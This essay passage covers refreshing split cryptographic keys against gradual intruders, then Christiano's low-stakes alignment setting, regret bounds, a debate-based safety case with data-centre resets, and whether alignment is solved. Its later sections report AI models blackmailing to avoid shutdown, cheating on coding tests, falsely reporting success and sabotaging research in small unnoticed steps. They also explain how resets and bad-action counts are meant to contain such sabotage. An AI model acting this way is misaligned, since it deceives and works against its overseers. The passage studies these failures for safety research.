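The bound on spending, b + rT, also applies to stolen pieces. Here r is the number of servers the intruder can enter per month, and b is the number it already holds at the start. Without a refresh, b + rT passes any threshold k if T is long enough. With a refresh every P months, the number of pieces that fit together never exceeds b + rP, so the secret is safe for as long as

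b + rP < k.

P, which the owner chooses, has replaced the horizon T. A rate limit can therefore bound a threshold harm permanently if the owner erases progress before it reaches the threshold. The purchasing firm's refunds had a similar effect, but the firm could not choose their pace.

The term b matters because a server briefly holds both its old and its new piece during a refresh. Herzberg and colleagues count a server the intruder controls at that moment as compromised in both periods. If the intruder enters one new server a month and is always inside one during the refresh, a monthly refresh gives the intruder 1 + 1 = 2 pieces, which is safe when k is 3, but a refresh every two months gives 1 + 2 = 3, which is unsafe.

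*Leakage-Resilient Computation via Matrix Refreshing* (2026) models a more gradual leak. At every refresh, the attacker learns a limited number of bits from each party, which it may compute from anything the party holds at that time, including the old and new shares together. This is a rate limit on information, since it caps the leakage at each refresh but not the total.

Real break-ins happen at irregular times, so suppose instead that each of the five servers has a 1% chance of a break-in every week, independently of the others, and that every break-in ends before the next refresh. The chance that the intruder learns the code within five years is then as follows.

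| Refresh | Chance within five years |
|---|---|
| Never | Over 99% |
| Yearly | 87% |
| Monthly | 4.3% |
| Weekly | 0.26% |
| Daily | 0.005% |

Once the interval is short, halving it cuts the chance to about a quarter, because two more break-ins have to follow the first within half the time. With a weekly refresh, the chance still accumulates to about 2.5% over fifty years, because this version doesn't strictly prevent three break-ins in one week.

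These figures depend heavily on the assumption that break-ins are independent. If all five servers run the same software, one flaw may let the intruder into all of them on the same afternoon, and no practical refresh interval would help. The fifty purchasing agents had the same weakness when one price alert reached them all. An owner can reduce this risk by using different software and operators for each server, though this costs more.

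### When an assumption fails

If the intruder gets three matching pieces within one period, it has the secret permanently. Later refreshes change the pieces but not the secret, so the owner has to replace the secret.

The servers also have to delete what they no longer need. Suppose server 3 keeps a record of the 61 it added in February. In March, the intruder finds the new piece, 1, subtracts 61 and wraps around to get the old piece, 41, which fits the 62 and the 97. Pivot's servers therefore erase the numbers they received and any temporary data along with the old piece. According to Ostrovsky and Yung, protection against a moving intruder is impossible if machines cannot erase parts of their memory. Backups, which saved PocketOS's database, are dangerous here because they may preserve old pieces.

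Even if the servers delete their data perfectly, an eavesdropper could record the encrypted messages between them for years. If somebody later breaks the encryption, an intruder could use the numbers in those messages to convert pieces stolen in one period into pieces for another.

Somebody also has to remove intruders. An intruder who stays inside every server it enters will occupy three by March and can then read three current pieces, however recently they were refreshed. Ostrovsky and Yung call the situation hopeless when infection outpaces recovery. Herzberg and colleagues assume that a reboot expels a detected intruder. Their protocol exposes a server that sends wrong numbers, but not an intruder who only reads and otherwise follows the rules. An owner may therefore want to reinstall every server on a schedule instead of waiting for an alarm.

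A clean server is still unsafe if the intruder has copied its private key, because the intruder could decrypt the numbers sent to that server at the next refresh and use them to update the stolen piece from outside. In the 1995 protocol, each server chooses a new key every period and signs the announcement with its old one. If a former intruder uses the stolen key to announce a false replacement, the other servers receive two conflicting announcements with valid signatures, which proves there was a break-in.

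A late refresh gives the intruder more time. If February's refresh slips to April, the intruder gets its third matching piece in March. It may be able to cause the delay itself by flooding the network. Herzberg and colleagues assume a common clock and messages that arrive instantly. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, describes a refresh that doesn't need these timing guarantees and tolerates some attacks that slow down machines or hold up messages. A delay then doesn't break the protocol, but the pieces the intruder already has stay useful until the refresh is complete.

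### Split keys in 2025 and 2026

Split keys suit cryptocurrency companies because whoever has the key to a wallet can irreversibly move everything in it. In March 2025, a month after thieves took $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, Coinbase published its code for splitting keys (Roberts, 2025). The security firm Cure53 had audited the code and found that the function for refreshing the pieces left out a check that its security proof required. Cure53 rated the problem low in severity and confirmed that Coinbase had fixed it by January 2025. Anyone can now use the code, but developers still have to decide how often to run the refresh.

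The Internet Computer, a blockchain network, splits keys that can control accounts on Bitcoin, Ethereum and other chains. It spreads its production keys over groups of at least 34 machines. Internet Computer's *Chain-key cryptography* explains that the machines redistribute a key whenever a group's membership changes, making departed machines' pieces useless. The public key stays the same, so users notice nothing. A network that redistributed keys only when membership changed would set no maximum for P, because a group could stay the same for years.

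Chainlink, which supplies outside data to blockchains, has a protocol that can also redistribute a key within the same group to stop an intruder who moves from server to server. Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues (2026), in *Chainlink DKG*, designed it for groups of 16 to 64 machines and for runs at most every 15 minutes. At that rate, an intruder would have 1/672 of the time that a weekly refresh allows. They rejected any design that is secure only if messages arrive on time, and tested theirs on up to 31 machines in seven regions. However, their security proof assumes that the attacker chooses all its targets at the start, while a patient intruder can choose the next server after seeing what the last one contained.

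The US standards agency NIST is collecting designs for split keys and related systems. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) requires each design to come with a proof that it withstands machines that actively misbehave. A design doesn't have to include a way of recovering from a moving intruder, but its designers must discuss how they would add one. This is slightly stricter than before, since *Security of threshold schemes in the Threshold Call* (Brandão, 2025) described that discussion as encouraged but not required.

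By October 2026, teams had presented 60 preliminary write-ups to NIST, which had not yet confirmed the deadlines for full submissions. Refreshing also works with newer kinds of key; *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) applies the same steps to a split version of ML-DSA, a US standard for signatures that should withstand quantum computers.

### What an owner can and cannot erase

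Refreshing works because the owner can invalidate stolen pieces without recovering them, and because no piece is useful by itself. Passwords and access tokens meet the first condition. If an attack requires working logins to three systems at once and the owner replaces all logins every week, a thief who steals one a month never has three that work. But a single login may be enough to cause harm while it works, as PocketOS's token was, and replacing it doesn't undo that harm. Likewise, when Anthropic's permissions to handle model weights expire, their holders can no longer copy the weights, but any copies they have already made still exist.

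Money that has left an account does not come back when the owner changes the password. The purchasing agent's firm could issue a new payment card every day without slowing its losses. Share purchases also stay valid, so the six-month intervals in Australian law slow an investor who is gradually building a stake but do not erase the investor's progress.

Herzberg and colleagues list secrets that their owners cannot simply replace, including medical records and Coca-Cola's formula. Refreshing the pieces of such a secret can protect it for decades, but only while an intruder has too few matching pieces to read it. Once somebody has read a medical record, refreshing cannot undo the disclosure. Refreshing Apple's privacy budget has the opposite effect, because it allows new reports without making the old ones useless.

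Even a perfectly protected key can cause harm when its owner's systems use it. Shamir imagined a company whose cheque-signing machine accepts pieces from any three executives and briefly assembles the key. Newer systems, such as the Internet Computer's, produce the signature without assembling the key, so a thief has no such moment to exploit. But an attacker or a confused agent that can get the servers to sign a transfer of everything in the wallet doesn't need any piece of the key. Preventing that requires a per-action limit on what the servers will sign.

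## Slow harm in theory: Christiano's low-stakes setting

The owner of a split key replaces its pieces before a thief has collected enough of them. The developer of an AI system can instead correct it by retraining it on examples of what it did wrong. In 2021, Christiano described a setting in which this would be enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions and care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new examples and retrain.

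Christiano divides the problem of building an aligned system, one that does what its developers intend, into two parts, low stakes and catastrophes. He proposes solving the low-stakes part first because it is easier. If the system mishandles an unfamiliar kind of request in this setting, the developer adds those cases to the training data, and the mistakes made in the meantime do little harm, so nobody has to anticipate every difficult case. The low-stakes setting excludes systems that could quickly seize resources or corrupt their own training, because retraining would come too late.

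### Stake, delay and number of decisions

The formal version uses three quantities. The stake, ρ (rho), is the most that any one decision can change the final outcome if the system behaves perfectly from then on, so it counts a decision's later consequences but not later mistakes. The delay, k, is the number of further decisions the system makes before training on a given decision can take effect. T is the total number of decisions.

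Christiano's goal is for the system to lose, compared with an aligned one, no more than the order of

ρk√T.

"The order of" allows a constant multiplier, which the examples here set to one. The product ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before a correction arrives, much as b + rT is the most an agent can spend before its owner reacts.

Suppose a customer-service agent can waste at most $10 per decision, and corrections take effect after 100 decisions.

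| Decisions | Loss if every decision is wrong | Christiano's target | Target per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $10 |
| 1 million | $10 million | $1 million | $1 |
| 100 million | $1 billion | $10 million | 10 cents |
| 10 billion | $100 billion | $100 million | 1 cent |

Each time the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, the average loss falls to a tenth and the total loss grows tenfold. Christiano cares about the average because the system's benefits presumably grow in proportion to the number of decisions and eventually far exceed the loss. This is less reassuring for an owner who would be ruined by a fixed total loss. With a danger point of $250,000 and a stake of $1,000, the target stops ruling out ruin after (250,000/1,000)² = 62,500 decisions. Halving the stake quadruples that number, whereas halving the refill rate of an ordinary rate limit only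 about doubles the time to the danger point.

### A three-month delay

The first row of the table shows another weakness. Until the system has made k² decisions, the target exceeds the loss from getting every decision wrong, so meeting it guarantees nothing. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day and takes three months to correct has a k of about 90,000. It would need 8.1 billion decisions, or about 22,000 years, to reach that point.

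Later mathematics is more encouraging. Qiu, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback*, study learners that find out late how well they did. For a broad class of problems, the loss grows with the square root of T plus the sum of all the delays. If every correction takes k decisions, this comes to about

ρ√(kT),

which is smaller than Christiano's target by a factor of √k. The bound becomes useful after k decisions, or three months in the example. After ten years, it allows a loss of about $5.7 million out of a possible $36.5 million.

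The delay includes the time it takes to recognise a mistake as well as the time to retrain. If a mistake's effects take two years to show, the delay is two years even for a developer who retrains every night. Christiano accepts that nobody can compute the true value of every decision in time. He would settle for a system that does as well as an aligned one, judged by the best estimates available when it acts.

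### Bowls and valleys

The square root comes from a compromise in how fast a system learns. After each decision, gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the system's settings slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. If each step has size s, small steps can add as much as A/s to the total loss, because the system takes a long time to reach good settings. Large steps can add as much as BsT, because each example changes the settings too much. (A and B depend on the problem.) The sum of the two is smallest when s is √(A/(BT)), where it equals 2√(ABT).

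This proof requires the loss to be convex, meaning its graph is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill from any starting point brings the system closer to the bottom. No method can guarantee slower growth than √T for every convex problem. If the bowl curves steeply enough everywhere, the loss can grow with the logarithm of T instead, so going from a million decisions to 100 million raises it by only about a third.

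Neural networks don't have convex losses, so training may get stuck at a poor solution. Christiano still expects a similar result, because poor training would also limit the aligned system used for comparison. In his view, any satisfactory method must already explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and that explanation provides most of what the bound needs. One reader objected that the alternative to deploying an AI may be a person or an older program, which could do better than the best model that training can find. This seems to me a valid objection to deployment, but it doesn't affect the argument about learning.

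*Online Non-Convex Learning* (Suggala and Netrapalli, 2019) proves that, even without convexity, a learner can limit the growth of its total loss to √T by adding random noise to its past losses and then finding settings that nearly minimise the sum. Without randomness, no method can make the average loss approach zero. The result supports Christiano's expectation about the shape of the curve but gives little information about its height. It assumes a near-perfect search for the best settings, and the bound on average loss contains the factor √(d³/T), where d is the number of settings. For a model with a billion settings, T would have to reach around 10²⁷ for that factor to fall to one.

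### One hundred harmless preconditions

A threshold harm can look low-stakes until just before it happens. Suppose an agent can cause a $100 million disaster only after putting 100 preconditions in place, such as access to a particular account, each harmless by itself. Under Christiano's definition, the first precondition costs almost nothing, because an agent that behaved perfectly afterwards would never complete the other 99. The same is true of the fiftieth. But once 99 are in place, the next one costs $100 million. Since ρ is the largest stake at any point, it is also $100 million, so the setting was never low-stakes.

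The definition therefore classifies the case correctly, but an owner who estimated ρ from the first 99 steps would get a value near zero. Retraining doesn't help, because an objective that scored each step by its true stake would give the agent no reason to avoid those 99 steps, and the first harmful example in the training data would be the disaster itself.

A developer who knows the preconditions could charge the agent $1 million for each, which lowers the stake per decision and gives the agent an early signal to learn from. With a delay of 100 decisions, the agent could still complete every precondition before the first correction. With a delay of ten, even the better bound, ρ√(kT), reaches $100 million after 1,000 decisions. Charging early delays the harm, but a permanent guarantee would also require the preconditions to lapse or somebody to undo them.

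Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, show how a single early action can cause lasting loss. A learner chooses an action in each round, and an opponent sets the losses. The opponent picks an action that the learner has probability p > 0 of taking in the first round. If the learner takes it then, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does; otherwise it loses nothing. Over T rounds the expected loss is about pT, so the average loss per round never approaches zero.

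The standard measure of regret in learning theory does not count this loss. It compares the available actions round by round with the past held fixed, and in each round they all incur the same loss. Christiano's definition does count it, by attributing all the first action's consequences to that action, but ρ is then about as large as T, which makes the target useless.

A weaker form of the guarantee holds if only the last m actions affect the loss. The learner can then repeat each choice for a whole batch of rounds, so that choices from earlier batches affect only the first m rounds of each batch. With a small set of actions, the total loss grows as T^(2/3), or about 10,000 after a million rounds, compared with about 1,000 at the √T rate. As with the purchasing firm's refunds, the effects of at least some of the agent's actions have to wear off.

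Another remedy is to let the agent ask before it acts. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) write in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all learning theory assumes a learner can recover from any error. In their "Heaven or Hell" example, one of two unlabelled actions leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. The agent cannot work out which to try, but a mentor who knows can tell it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe unless it keeps asking constantly. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, though, the agent can ask less and less often and still do almost as well as the mentor.

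This relies on the agent noticing when a situation is unfamiliar, and on similar situations requiring similar actions. Both assumptions are weaker near a threshold. A world with 99 preconditions in place looks much like one with 98, but the safe action may be very different.

### Deterioration in a thousand pieces

Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. He did not claim that these low stakes would make AI safe. If people couldn't understand what the AI was doing, it could still do enormous damage through a thousand small steps that nobody recognised as harmful. This differs from a creeping takeover, where shareholders can at least see what the buyer is doing, even if they fail to stop it.

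Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, give a formula that shows the cost of unrecognised harm. If training leaves a share ε of decisions wrong because its objective doesn't catch them, the bound becomes the order of

ρk√T + ρεT.

Retraining never reduces the second term, because the objective doesn't count the unrecognised mistakes as errors. If ε is 1% for the customer-service agent, this term adds $100,000 to the $1 million target after a million decisions. The two terms are equal after 100 million decisions, and after 10 billion the second is $1 billion while the first is $100 million. The average loss levels off at ten cents a decision, so the total grows in proportion to time, as it can under a plain rate limit.

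Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, rely on the low-stakes setting to argue that a company could safely use a capable AI for research. The AI works in an isolated data centre for, say, 12 hours and sends out a paper, after which the company resets the data centre. During training and use, two AI systems debate whether an answer is right, and a simulated human judge decides who wins. The company has to show that sabotage would take at least some number Z of bad actions and that the AI cannot take that many in one run.

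For example, if a run has 1,000 actions and sabotage takes 20 bad ones, an AI with an error rate of 1% takes only about ten bad actions per run on average. Two runs that built on each other would be enough. The reset is meant to prevent this build-up, as refreshing a split key does, but it clears only the data centre. If researchers believe a subtly misleading paper, they carry its conclusions into the next run. Buhl and colleagues list this kind of slow sabotage as a weakness and say that the overall argument is not yet strong.

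Answers that are each acceptable can also be harmful together. *Unexploitable search*, by researchers at the same institute, considers an AI that gives scientists sound advice on which experiments to run but consistently fails to mention what they have overlooked. It proposes training the AI in a game that makes it vary its choices among good answers, so that it can't steer all of them towards a hidden aim. A commenter replied that if people would recognise the omission once somebody pointed it out, an ordinary objective could already penalise it. The harder case is a flaw that people would not recognise even with a good explanation.

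### Has retraining already solved it?

Some readers think that developers have largely solved the low-stakes problem. In a later comment on Christiano's post, one declared it solved, and said that the problem of finding a good training objective was therefore mostly solved too. As support, the commenter noted that stories of AI disaster now rely more on sudden, irreversible moves by deceptive systems.

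Good evidence supports part of this. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike of Anthropic reports that simple additions to the training data reduced one family of misbehaviour, including blackmail to avoid being shut down, to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that basic methods for supervising capable systems had worked better than he expected. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents finding the fixes themselves for ten known kinds of failure.

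All of these successes involve measurable failures. Anthropic calls such failures a natural place to test automated research because many have public benchmarks. Leike describes the present as "easy mode", since people can still read and understand what models produce, and says his team made little progress in 2025 on difficult tasks without clear right answers. Even measurable failures persist in hard conditions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

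The commenter's conclusion is therefore too broad. Retraining works well on slow harm that people recognise, but Christiano's low-stakes problem also includes harm that they miss. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* makes the same point about systems that are smarter than their overseers and may make mistakes too subtle for anyone to label.

Leike hopes to avoid supervising such systems directly. Developers would first build an AI that is about as good as people at alignment research, check its work while they can still follow it, and let it tackle the harder problem. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that checking would be enough, even if the AI had no hidden aims, because training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. In physics, later experiments eventually expose a mistaken theory, but a mistaken judgement that an AI is safe may come to light only after its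 developer has deployed it.

Leike suggests having models replicate their most interesting results many times. How much this helps depends on whether the copies make the same mistakes. Ten independent checkers that each miss an error 30% of the time would all miss it about once in 170,000 cases, but ten copies of one model with a shared blind spot could all miss it 30% of the time.
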